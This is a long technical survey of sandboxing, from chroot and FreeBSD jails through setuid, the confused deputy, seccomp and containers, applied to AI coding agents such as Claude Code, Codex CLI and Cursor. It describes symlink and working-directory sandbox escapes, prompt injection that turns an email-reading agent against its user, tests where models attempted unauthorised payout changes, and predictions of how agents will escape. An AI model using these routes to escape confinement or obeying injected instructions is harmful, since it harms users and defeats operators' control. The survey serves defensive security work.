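The older path problems also returned in 2026. In January, the FreeBSD Project's *Jail escape by a privileged user via nullfs* (2026) reported that a limitation in how the kernel looked up paths let a jailed root user leave its part of the file tree if the administrator had allowed it to mount directories, an option that is off by default. A month later, the FreeBSD Project's *Jail chroot escape via fd exchange with a different jail* (2026) described a new form of the leftover handle. If an administrator had given two jails a shared directory, cooperating processes could pass directory handles between them. A process that received one could start outside its own root directory and move up the file tree without reaching the directory where the kernel's check would have stopped it, the same condition as in Harris's three lines 43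 years earlier. The FreeBSD Project released a patch but warned that administrators must still prevent ordinary users on the host from passing such handles into a jail.

### File tools that judge paths for themselves

With chroot and jails, the kernel works out where a path leads. Many agents' file tools do this in the harness or in a separate program instead. The user picks a folder, usually called the workspace, and the tool checks that each path the model requests is inside it before reading or writing. The tool generally runs with all of the user's permissions, so if it wrongly accepts a path, the kernel will still allow anything those permissions allow.

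The simplest mistake is to check a path by comparing it as text. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server gives agents access to chosen folders through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server accepted any path that began with the name of a permitted folder. If "notes" were permitted, a neighbouring folder called "notes-private" would pass too. Beber's *EscapeRoute* disclosed the flaw for the security company Cymulate, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-54794* credits him with finding the same one in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) attributes the Claude Code flaw to matching prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. A canonical path is the full path after the system has resolved every link and every reference to a parent folder, and a sound check compares it one folder at a time.

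Symbolic links cause more trouble, because a path can look right and still lead elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records that the Filesystem server also had this flaw, so a link inside a permitted folder could lead to files outside it. Cymulate considered this the more serious of the two flaws because it could let an attacker run code on the machine. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both. In August 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) described a similar problem in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal. A malicious project could use links to overwrite files elsewhere, even in the mode that was supposed to limit writing to the workspace.

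A list of forbidden files has the same weakness. Users could deny Claude Code access to a particular file, but before version 2.1.7 it could still read that file through a link with another name, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). The rule applied to only one of the file's names rather than to the file itself.

The standard repair is to resolve the link first, and the safe choice when that fails is to refuse the path. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) explains that Cursor resolved paths before writing, but when that failed, it wrote to the original path without asking the user. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

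A Claude Code flaw from April 2026 is harder to blame on a single check. Commands ran in a sandbox that stopped them from writing outside the workspace, but they could create a link that pointed outside. The harness ran outside the sandbox, so when it later wrote to a path that went through the link, the write landed outside the workspace. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* notes that neither the command nor the harness could have written there on its own. A developer who tested the two separately could easily have missed the flaw. Version 2.1.64 fixed it.

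### Letting the model choose the boundary

The Seventh Edition allowed only the super-user to call chroot, so an ordinary confined process couldn't move its own root. Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 lacked such protection. The model could choose the working directory for a command it proposed, and a bug could make the harness treat that directory as the area where the sandbox permitted writing. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, from September 2025, this could allow writing and running commands wherever the Codex process had permission. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. The flaw didn't affect the sandbox's ban on network access, which didn't depend on the path.

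Nine months later, MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) recorded nearly the same mistake in Cursor. Its sandbox let each command write to its working directory, and the agent could set that directory to a place outside the workspace. The agent could then overwrite the program that applied the sandbox, so that later commands ran outside the sandbox. This breaks Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Ravia (2026), in *DuneSlide*, reported both Cursor flaws for the security company Cato and showed that prompt injection could trigger them. The public records for the two flaws listed no known exploitation when the records were published in June 2026, and Cursor 3.0 fixed both flaws.

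The same few mistakes appeared in products from different companies within about a year, after decades of public warnings about symbolic links. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described link flaws in six coding assistants and revived the 2007 argument over what counts as a bug. AWS, Google and Cursor fixed the flaws in their products. Anthropic said the issue was outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, and added that it had shipped a warning before Wiz's report.

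Since May 2026, OpenAI's tests for Codex CLI have checked that an attempt to write through a link out of the workspace fails and leaves the outside file unchanged, according to the blog post *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* (2026). But better path handling in the harness can't remove the check-use gap, in which something may change the path after the harness resolves it and before the harness opens the file. *Path-Prefix Bypass*, a glossary entry from the security firm Zealynx, recommends having the kernel enforce the boundary, for example with a Linux call that refuses any path leading out of a chosen directory. The kernel then follows the path and opens the file in a single request, so the harness doesn't have to predict where the path will lead.

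### What to expect from agents

An agent confined only by a path check in its harness will probably escape through a path that the harness misinterprets, most likely because of links or working directories. The harness will usually have permission to open the file already, so the agent won't need to bypass the kernel's permission checks. Some of these escapes will probably be accidental, because real projects contain symbolic links, and an agent may follow one out of the workspace to finish a task without detecting that it has left.

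Moving the check into the kernel should make such escapes much rarer. Those that remain should look more like past escapes from chroot and jails, exploiting a directory handle left open, a helper outside the sandbox that follows the agent's links, or a process with more authority than its task requires. Neither kind of path limit restricts network access, so an agent that can't open files outside its workspace can still send out everything inside it if the operator has left a connection open.

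## Setuid programs, and helpers with more authority than the program they serve

Chroot and path checks limit which files a process can name, but what it may do with them depends on its user ID. Unix lets ordinary users start setuid programs, which run under another user's ID, often root's. Such a program has more authority than the person using it, so a confined process that can misuse it may get past its own limits.

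### The setuid bit

Changing a password is the usual example. Early Unix kept everyone's encrypted passwords in one file. Ana needs to be able to change her own password but not Ben's. Ordinary file permissions can't enforce this because they apply to the whole file, not to individual lines.

Unix solves the problem with an extra permission bit on program files, called set-user-ID or setuid. Root owns the password-changing program, which has this bit set. When Ana starts the program, the kernel uses root's ID for the new process's permission checks but keeps a record that Ana started it. The program reads that record, asks for her old password and changes only her line in the password file. Her shell runs under her own ID the whole time.

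Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on setuid in 1973. According to Gwyn (1989), in *Patent on UNIX set-UID*, the patent describes a hardware version because nobody was sure that software was patentable. The patent, *Protection of Data File Contents* (Ritchie, 1979), gives the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has consumed. Users may reasonably want to see their own record, but the others are private. With a setuid program, the file's owner can enforce any rule that a program can express, and the mechanism needs one bit per file. Lampson had already proposed a more general scheme for controlling access, but Ritchie thought it was too complex to have caught on.

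A setuid program gets all of its owner's authority, however little its job needs. The password program has to change one line of one file, but as root it could change any file on the machine, and only its own code limits it to that line. Ana chooses its arguments, its working directory and much of its environment. If the program handles any of these wrongly, she may be able to use root's authority for something else. A confined process can often start the same programs, and each one it can start adds to its attack surface.

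### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff also made the compiler record statistics about which language features people used, and it stored these in a file named STAT in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write to that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including BILL, the company's billing records.

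Then a user gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in other directories, but users had good reasons to put it there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code for debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, and they could have noticed the problem only by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

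Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the call covered only files.

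### Capabilities

Hardy concluded that the system should have used capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies something and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL could not supply a capability for it. This would prevent what went wrong at Tymshare, where the compiler received a file name from the user and looked it up with its own authority.

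An open file descriptor in Unix works in much the same way. A set of lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, suggests that a small launcher with limited authority could open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. The risk is that a descriptor reaches a process that should never have it, as happened in the FreeBSD jail escape of February 2026, so a system built on capabilities has to control who can pass them to whom.

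Hardy himself warned that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. This is a serious obstacle for Unix, where nearly every program opens files by name. Users also refer to files by name, so a trusted program still has to turn what they type into a capability. Hardy reported that the feared problems with storage and speed did not occur, but he was the senior architect at Key Logic, which made KeyKOS, a capability-based system.

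Habitat Chronicles (2017), a pro-capability blog, attributes resistance to capabilities partly to academic tribalism and engineers' "often healthy wariness of novelty". The work of rewriting existing software is probably a bigger reason. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access control are fundamentally different, so the dispute is about more than notation. But capabilities don't prevent every mistake. A compiler with the right capabilities for its debugging output and its statistics file could still mix them up and write the debugging output over the statistics.

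Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for portions of root's authority that a process can hold separately. These are not references to particular files, and they don't solve Hardy's confused deputy problem.

### Giving authority up again

Unix has its own version of Tymshare's hat-switching call. A setuid program can give up root's ID temporarily, while it does something risky for the user, or permanently. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) compared how Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD handled this and found differences in the rules that regularly led programmers to make mistakes.

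A process has three user IDs. The real ID shows who started it, the effective ID is the one the kernel normally checks, and the saved ID is an earlier one that the process can return to. A program drops root temporarily by removing it from the effective ID and leaving it in the saved ID, and permanently by removing it from all three. On Linux and Solaris, the standard call, setuid(), changed all three if the process was running as root, but otherwise changed only the effective ID. On FreeBSD it always changed all three. The call returned success in every case, so a program could pass its tests on FreeBSD but still be able to regain root on Linux without its programmer realizing it.

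These differences had built up over time. Early Unix gave a process no way to drop root temporarily, and the two main branches of Unix, System V and BSD, each added its own way to do so. The POSIX standard then let each system decide which processes had "appropriate privileges" to make the full change.

Chen and colleagues didn't trust the manuals or their own reading of the kernel code, so they wrote a program that put a process into each combination of IDs, made each call and recorded the result. Three 32-bit IDs have 2⁹⁶ combinations, but the kernel treats all ordinary users alike for this purpose, so the program needed only the eight combinations of root and one ordinary user. The results revealed errors in the manual pages of Red Hat Linux and FreeBSD, and a Linux kernel bug that could leave a process with root's access to files after it had removed root from all three IDs.

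This confusion led to two flaws in Sendmail, a widely used mail program. Version 8.10.1 tried to give up root before handling risky requests, but a Linux kernel bug let the user who started it keep it from giving up root completely, even though the system call reported success. Sendmail's developers later had it run with the privileges of a less powerful group instead of root's. But the call they used to give up those privileges did so permanently only in a process running as root, so Sendmail could still regain them. In both cases, an attacker still needed another flaw to take control of Sendmail. Chen and colleagues advised programmers to use a newer call that sets each ID explicitly, then check the IDs and confirm that an attempt to regain root fails.

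Sudo, which runs chosen commands as root for users approved by the administrator, had a similar flaw much later. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) explains that when sudo failed to drop its privileges before starting a mail program, it continued anyway. That failure would not normally happen, but Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) reports that a user could cause it by changing the rules of AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that restricts what programs can do. Users could change those rules through a confused deputy. Any program could open AppArmor's control files for writing, and the kernel checked permission only when data was written, so an ordinary user could open a file and have a setuid program write to it.

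The AppArmor flaws had existed since 2017, according to *Unprivileged users could exploit AppArmor bugs to gain root access* (Paganini, 2026). Ubuntu released fixes for the kernel and sudo. A newer version of sudo, rewritten in Rust, was unaffected because its developers had decided it should not send email, so it did not start a mail program.

### Sudo's chroot option

The sudo flaw mentioned in the discussion of chroot, CVE-2025-32463, came from an attempt to improve a check. Sudo 1.9.3 added an option to run a command with a different root directory (Miller, 2020, *sudo 1.9.3 released*). At first, sudo put the chosen directory's name in front of the command's path when comparing the command with the administrator's list. Sudo 1.9.14 instead entered the new root directory before making the comparison (Miller, 2023, *sudo 1.9.14 released*). The change was reasonable because the kernel would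 follow the path and sudo would not have to predict where it led.

Sudo was running as root while it did this, and the user could choose the directory. Sudo still needed system configuration and library code to finish evaluating its rules, and it now looked for them in that directory, where the user could supply both. A local user could therefore run commands as root that the administrator had never approved. The Tymshare compiler had much the same flaw, because it used its own authority on a name that someone else had chosen.

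Miller (2025) announced the fix in *CVE-2025-32463* on 30 June 2025, just over two years after the release that introduced the flaw. Version 1.9.17p1 reversed the 2023 change. Miller also marked the chroot option for removal because it was error-prone and few people seemed to use it. On 29 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting.

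The kernel's designers had anticipated this danger, so Linux does not let ordinary processes call chroot. According to the kernel documentation, such a process could otherwise make a setuid program read a substitute password file. Sudo bypassed this restriction by calling chroot on the process's behalf.

### The no_new_privs flag

The same documentation describes the ban on chroot as one of several "ad-hoc fixes" and offers a more general one, a flag named no_new_privs. Linux has had the flag since version 3.5 in 2012. Any process can set it on itself, every process it starts inherits it, and no process can remove it. From then on, starting a program can't give a process authority that it could not have used before. If Ana runs the password-changing program under the flag, it starts normally but runs under her own ID, so it can't edit the password file.

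The no_new_privs flag covers all setuid programs at once, so an administrator doesn't have to find and assess each one. It also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. A process confined with the flag could not have become root by running the flawed versions of sudo. The flag also prevents sandboxed programs from using setuid programs for legitimate purposes, such as changing a password, but they seldom need to do this.

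However, the flag doesn't affect authority that a process already holds, or programs that were already running. A confined process can still send requests to a service that runs as root outside the sandbox, if the service accepts them. The remedy is to give that service less authority or to divide it up. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split a program into parts with different levels of privilege, so that a mistake in an unprivileged part doesn't give an attacker the authority of the rest.

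### The agent as deputy

Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise her email, and a message from a stranger with no account on her machine tells the agent to forward her tax records. The agent can read the records and send mail because Ana can, so if it follows the instructions, it uses her authority for the stranger. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares this kind of prompt injection to the classic confused deputy, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats it as a way around authorisation. On this view, besides blocking malicious text, the operator has to ask "what authority can untrusted content cause to be exercised".

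The comparison is useful but inexact in two ways. First, Hardy's compiler could have kept its two sources of authority apart if the operating system had given it a way. A language model receives Ana's request and the stranger's message as text in the same context, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures, notes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Marking the untrusted parts reduces the risk but does not remove it. Second, the agent's process never changes its user ID. It runs as Ana and opens Ana's files, so the kernel allows the access and no_new_privs has nothing to block.

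A better place for the check is between the model's request and the action. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the details of each call against rules the model can't change. An agent with permission to update a payout account could therefore fill in an attacker's account number, and the toolkit would accept it if the format was right.

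Models do make such requests. In tests of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60 percent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19 percent. One flagship, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The tests counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with a list of permitted tools, approved values such as account numbers, and a spending limit, and refuses anything that doesn't match. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals and try again. An earlier prototype had accepted "not a number" as an amount of money, because that value is never greater than the limit. The tests were small and run by the control's own designer, but the approach is sound for payments. It resembles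 Ritchie's accounting program, which had access to every record but would show a user only one. The approach helps less with shell commands, whose effects nobody can list in advance.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison with Unix by treating the model as an untrusted user, the software that runs it as the kernel, and its tools as system calls. The paper examines four general-purpose assistants of the kind made popular by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines with access to their files and accounts. In all four, trusted and untrusted data shared one context, and the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. A successful attack on one of these agents may therefore also compromise its file-access checks, whereas a Unix kernel is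 protected from the programs it controls.

Pirch and colleagues recommend giving each added skill only the permissions it needs, and cite setuid and sudo as the ways Unix raises authority for a single task. A weather skill, for example, doesn't need to read email. The aim is right, but setuid is a poor model for it, because a setuid program can do everything its owner can. Narrow permissions enforced by the harness would be closer to what Hardy wanted. They would also be harder to use, since people tire of approval requests and tend to grant too much, as Pirch and colleagues acknowledge.

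### Services that act for the agent

A sandboxed agent also gives instructions to helpers that have some authority it lacks. The harness usually runs outside the sandbox and edits files at the model's request. A package proxy downloads software for a sandbox that can't reach the internet directly, and a service at an approved network address may accept uploads as well as answer queries.

The Claude Code flaw of April 2026 was a confused deputy of this kind, because the harness followed a sandboxed command's link out of the workspace. Pirch and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a malicious skill replaces a trusted tool with its own version and the agent keeps calling it under the old name. In both cases, a less trusted party changed what a name referred to.

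The fix is usually the one Hardy proposed, or an approximation of it. A helper can open files with the agent's authority instead of its own, or accept only files that the agent has already opened. A proxy can offer a few fixed operations and hold only the credentials it needs. These measures are harder to apply to a service that its operator didn't design for confinement, because the operator may not know everything the service can do.

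### Where to expect the next escapes

The history of setuid programs suggests that an agent in a well-built sandbox will often escape through a helper that does something it has permission to do, in response to a request its designers didn't expect. The agent may need no unusual skill to make that request. Setuid programs themselves should rarely be the route, at least where the sandbox sets no_new_privs. More escapes should go through services already running outside the sandbox and harness code that handles files for the agent.

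The harm from prompt injection should be proportional to the authority the user gave the agent, even when every file permission works correctly. Better models will reduce the number of successful attacks, but the possible damage from each will stay the same until operators narrow that authority. If published agent escapes turned out to depend mainly on kernel flaws rather than helpers, the confused deputy would be a much less useful guide than this record suggests.

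## System-call filters, from Janus to seccomp

A process under chroot and no_new_privs can still connect to the network, signal other processes and read any file in its part of the directory tree that its user has permission to read. Each of these actions requires a system call, because in the traditional Unix design a process has no other way to affect anything outside its own memory. A checker that intercepts system calls and blocks the harmful ones could therefore confine any program, including one that nobody has examined.

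### Janus

In the mid-1990s, web browsers handed files they couldn't display to other programs. One of these, Ghostscript, displayed documents written in PostScript, a full programming language. Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of code, and older versions let a malicious document read or write the user's files. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite all such programs securely, so they restricted the requests the programs could make to the operating system (*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, 1996).

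Janus was an ordinary process that used a debugging feature of Solaris, a version of Unix, to watch another process. When the watched program made a system call that Janus had to check, Solaris suspended the program and woke Janus. Janus compared the call and its arguments with a policy, then either let the call proceed or made it fail. It refused anything the policy did not explicitly allow, and it also monitored any new process the program started. Janus checked files when the program opened them, so it didn't intercept later reads and writes, which helped keep the slowdown negligible.

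Goldberg and colleagues also ran two ordinary shells under Janus. Users saw no sign of the restrictions until they tried something forbidden, and then the shell printed an error. Janus improved on the restricted shell because a shell started from an editor came under the same policy as the editor, so nobody had to know which programs had shell escapes.

Janus was kept out of the kernel so that users could install it without an administrator and a mistake in it could not weaken existing protections. It had only about 2,100 lines of code. But Janus and the kernel were separate programs that had to interpret every request the same way.

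### Where Janus and the kernel disagreed

In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described what had gone wrong over several rewrites of Janus. By then a small kernel module intercepted system calls, but a process outside the kernel still decided whether to allow them.

Some errors arose because Janus kept its own record of information the kernel already had. It recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it. The program could later use a call that Janus's programmers had overlooked to make the same descriptor refer to a different connection, and Janus would then rely on an outdated record. The mistake lasted for years, although the programmers were experienced with Unix and several other people read the code. Janus also resolved file paths itself and got some of them wrong, as agents' file tools did two decades later. The fix in both cases was to get the information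 from the kernel, which for paths also removed several hundred lines from Janus.

Other errors came from incomplete mediation. Janus guarded the calls that open files, but a crashing program can create a file by dumping its memory to disk, and one process can pass an open file to another. A system service might also look up account details for a program that was not allowed to read them. Garfinkel advised developers to learn every route to a resource, which is sound but hard to follow with an interface as large as Unix's.

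Refusing a call could also do harm. Many programs start as root, try to drop root privileges and never check whether they succeeded. If a sandbox refuses the call that drops them, the program carries on as root. Garfinkel found this problem in several common FreeBSD services after a casual look, and recommended either allowing such calls or stopping the program. In the original Janus, Solaris could only report a refused call as an interrupted one, and some programs retried forever, so Janus killed a program after 100 identical refusals in a row.

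Symbolic links caused the most trouble. Garfinkel considered three policies that refused progressively more of the calls that create, rename or follow links. Under each, a path could still lead elsewhere after Janus had approved it. Refusing calls could not close this gap between check and use, so Garfinkel looked at making programs open files in a safer sequence or through a trusted proxy.

### Watson's study of check-use gaps

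*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, August 2007) showed how common a related gap was. A file path or network address is usually too long to pass to the kernel directly, so a program passes its location in memory instead. The checker copies the contents and checks them, then the kernel makes a second copy and acts on that one. Another process that shares the memory can change the contents between the two copies.

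Watson tested three systems: GSWTK, CerbNG and Systrace. Of the 23 Unix checkers that came with GSWTK, 16 had at least one flaw of this kind. CerbNG tried to make the relevant memory read-only during a call, but Watson found mistakes in that defence too. Systrace shipped with OpenBSD and NetBSD, and Watson attacked two programs that relied on it. The attacks made a prerelease version of sudo log false commands, and they let a process in Sysjail, an imitation of FreeBSD jails, use a network address that the jail should have denied it.

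The cause was concurrency, in which processes run at the same time or take turns. On a machine with two processors, the attacker's second process can run while the kernel is handling the first one's call. On a single processor, it can run when the kernel pauses, for example to wait for the disk. The gap in GSWTK often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or at most about five millionths of a second on Watson's machine. With sudo it lasted more than 430,000 cycles. Watson's attacks succeeded every time, even with the shorter gap.

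GSWTK made its decisions inside the kernel and was still vulnerable, so moving the checker there was not enough. Watson observed that such checkers look like Anderson's reference monitor, since they run on every call, have the kernel's protection and avoid complex changes to the kernel. But they checked a copy of the request, and the kernel then read the request again and acted on the second reading, which could be different.

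One repair is to copy the arguments once and have the checker and the kernel use the same copy. A more thorough repair is to run the check at the point where the kernel uses the file or connection, while the kernel holds a lock that prevents changes. Watson had helped design a framework that does this for FreeBSD, and Linux has one called Linux Security Modules. *Exploiting races in system call wrappers* (Edge, 2007) reports that well-behaved Linux software was not vulnerable to the attack. Sysjail's developers withdrew their software within days, according to a news item forwarded to a BSD users' mailing list (Wright, 2007, *Cambridge Researcher Breaks OpenBSD Systrace*).

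### Seccomp checks only numbers

Linux's filter, seccomp, avoids Watson's gap by examining much less. Its strict mode, from 2005, permits only four calls: read, write, exit and one for returning from an interruption. The kernel kills a thread that makes any other call. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* recommends strict mode for number-crunching programs that run untrusted code. Such a program can receive input and send back a result over a connection that is already open, but it can't open a file, so few ordinary programs would work under it.

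Filter mode arrived in Linux 3.5 in 2012 and lets a process install its own rules, which its child processes inherit. For each call, the rules receive the call's number, its arguments as up to six plain numbers, and the calling convention, because the same processor may support more than one numbering of the calls. They can't read the process's memory. A short policy might look like this:

```
if the calling convention is not the expected one: kill the process
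if the call is read, write, exit or open:          allow it
if the call is socket and argument 1 is LOCAL:     allow it
otherwise:                                         return an error
```

Suppose a program under this policy tries to connect to a website. It first makes the socket call, with a number that stands for the internet as its first argument. The call uses the expected convention, but it isn't on the second line and its argument doesn't match LOCAL, so the program gets an error instead of a socket and can't connect.

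Now suppose it tries to open /home/ana/thesis. The filter receives the number for open and the memory address where the path begins. The second line allows the call, and the kernel then reads the path and applies its usual permission test. The policy could not have allowed the thesis and refused Ana's tax records, because the filter receives the path's address but not the path itself.

A seccomp filter can check the numbers passed in a system call but can't follow pointers to memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction protects filters from the gaps between check and use that were common in earlier systems. No other thread can change the numbers once the call has begun. The restriction also means that a filter can't tell one file or website from another. The documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."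 Filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach.

Filters still need care because the same system-call number can stand for different calls under different calling conventions, so the policy checks the convention first. The kernel also sometimes ignores half of an argument that the filter examined in full. Before Linux 4.8, a debugging process could change a call after the filter had approved it. Developers fixed this by running the filter again.

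A process without administrator privileges must set no_new_privs before it installs a filter. Otherwise a user could start a setuid program under a filter that falsely reported success when the program tried to give up root, deliberately causing the failure that Garfinkel had found happening by accident.

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can also refer a call to an outside supervisor, much as the kernel module in the later Janus did. The supervisor can then make decisions based on file names, but this brings back the check-use gap if it reads a name from the program's memory and then lets the kernel read it again. The supervisor can avoid the gap by opening the file itself and giving the program the descriptor.

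Landlock, added to Linux in 2021, is a simpler way to restrict most file access. It uses the Linux Security Modules framework. A process names the directories it needs and what it may do in them, and the kernel applies those limits after it has found the file, so the process can't use a symbolic link in a permitted directory to open a file outside the permitted directories. Unlike chroot, Landlock doesn't require root.

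### New kernel interfaces and old filters

A filter's author can only write rules for system calls that already exist. In 2019, Linux gained io_uring, a faster way to read files and use the network. A program sets up a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, adds requests to it and collects the results later. As grith's *73% of What We Blocked in a Month Was One Syscall* explains, the queued requests are not separate system calls, so seccomp doesn't check them. A filter can block the call that creates the queue, but if it allows that call, it can't control which files or connections the program then requests. The assumption behind Janus, that a checker could judge each effect by its own system call, no longer holds.

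The new code also had many flaws. Google (2023) reported that 60 percent of the past year's submissions to its reward programme for Linux kernel exploits had used io_uring. It had paid about $1 million for these, out of $1.8 million since the programme began in 2020. All the submissions that got past Google's experimental defences used io_uring. These figures do not measure all kernel vulnerabilities, because researchers seeking rewards look where others have recently found them. They also concern mistakes in the kernel rather than missing filter rules. Even so, they were good grounds for keeping untrusted programs away from io_uring. Google decided that only trusted components should use it. It disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from reaching it, according to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*.

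The Linux manual recommends listing permitted calls instead of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden calls needs updating whenever the kernel gains a dangerous one. A list of permitted calls can also go out of date, but less dangerously. In version 2.26, the standard C library switched from open to a newer call, openat. The pseudocode policy doesn't mention openat, so it would stop most current programs from opening any file, and users would quickly notice. But a list of permitted calls doesn't help if its maintainers allow a new interface that later gains more operations. Docker, a container system, still allowed io_uring by default in 2020, according to reader comments on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020), and has blocked it since version 25.0.

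### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI's Codex command-line tool uses these mechanisms to confine the commands its model proposes. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Codex used Landlock on Linux to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists the default as seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with its own view of the file tree. Codex makes that tree read-only except for the workspace and temporary directories. Git's records and Codex's own settings stay read-only even inside the workspace, presumably because programs outside the sandbox use them later. *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the public code for this part of Codex, also sets no_new_privs.

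Like the pseudocode policy, the network filter checks a socket call by the number for the type of connection, but it is a list of prohibitions. On 6 February 2026, more than two and a half years after Google published its figures, OpenAI's developers added io_uring's three calls to the list in a change titled *fix(linux-sandbox): block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy*. OpenAI had a practical reason to prefer prohibitions, since a coding agent runs compilers, test suites and package managers whose needs nobody can list in full. However, its developers have to update the list as the kernel changes.

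Kernel limits have the clearest advantage over judging a command's text when the command's effects depend on the project's files, as with `make test`. The kernel applies its limits after the shell has expanded any shorthand, and they cover every process that `make` starts, whether the model wrote the code or found it in the project. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package managers and test runners all inherit the same limits.

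Codex still uses the text of commands for some decisions. A user can write rules that let commands with a particular beginning run outside the sandbox. A mistake in such a rule is serious because it removes all the kernel's limits from that command, and these rules have every problem that lists of permitted commands have. For other requests to leave the sandbox, Codex can ask the user or a second model to review the command. If the review fails or times out, the command doesn't run. These checks can consider things the kernel can't, such as whether the user wanted a particular upload. By default, though, nobody reviews commands that stay inside the sandbox, so an agent can still delete useful work there.

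Codex gives commands no network access by default. If the user turns access on, commands can contact any address unless the user also enables a proxy that checks each destination. Codex needs the proxy because seccomp can't read a destination address from memory. Before the proxy allows a site's name, it looks up the site's numerical address and rejects it if it is private, but the name may lead to a different address by the time the connection opens. This is the same gap Watson described, with a name lookup in place of shared memory. OpenAI acknowledges that the lookup only reduces this risk, and recommends egress controls (limits on which outside addresses a program can contact) at a lower level for anyone who expects such an attack.

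An agent under a kernel-enforced filter is most likely to escape by using a kernel interface that the rules don't cover, or by getting approval for a command that then runs outside the sandbox. It should seldom escape by making the filter misread the numbers in a system call. Gaps between checking a request and carrying it out should appear mainly in harnesses and proxies, where different programs do the two steps. Seccomp also can't protect the kernel from flaws in the calls it permits, and a coding agent needs it to permit a great many calls.

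## Containers and the kernel they share

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel restricts in several ways at once. Most of these restrictions appeared in earlier mechanisms. The processes get their own file tree, as under chroot; a root account with reduced powers, as in a FreeBSD jail; and a seccomp filter. Container tools let a developer apply all of these with one command, without knowing how any of them work. That convenience helped containers spread, but it also led to a good share of the escapes from them.

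### How a container starts

Suppose Ana uses Docker, the best-known container tool, to run her agent's commands in a container. She picks an image, a packaged file tree with the programs and libraries the agent needs. Docker passes the image and a list of settings to a smaller program called the runtime, usually runc. The runtime starts a process and applies the restrictions before running the first program from the image. Everything that program starts inherits the same restrictions.

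Some of the restrictions are namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of something the kernel otherwise keeps for the whole machine. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) describes seven types. A mount namespace gives the agent's processes their own file tree, so /home/ana leads to whatever the image holds there. A network namespace gives them their own addresses and connections. A process namespace gives them their own process numbers, so they can't refer to Ana's other processes, let alone stop them.

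Control groups limit the resources a container's processes can use, including memory and processor time. Docker set no default limit on either when Lin and colleagues tested it, so a runaway test suite in Ana's container could have slowed the whole machine.

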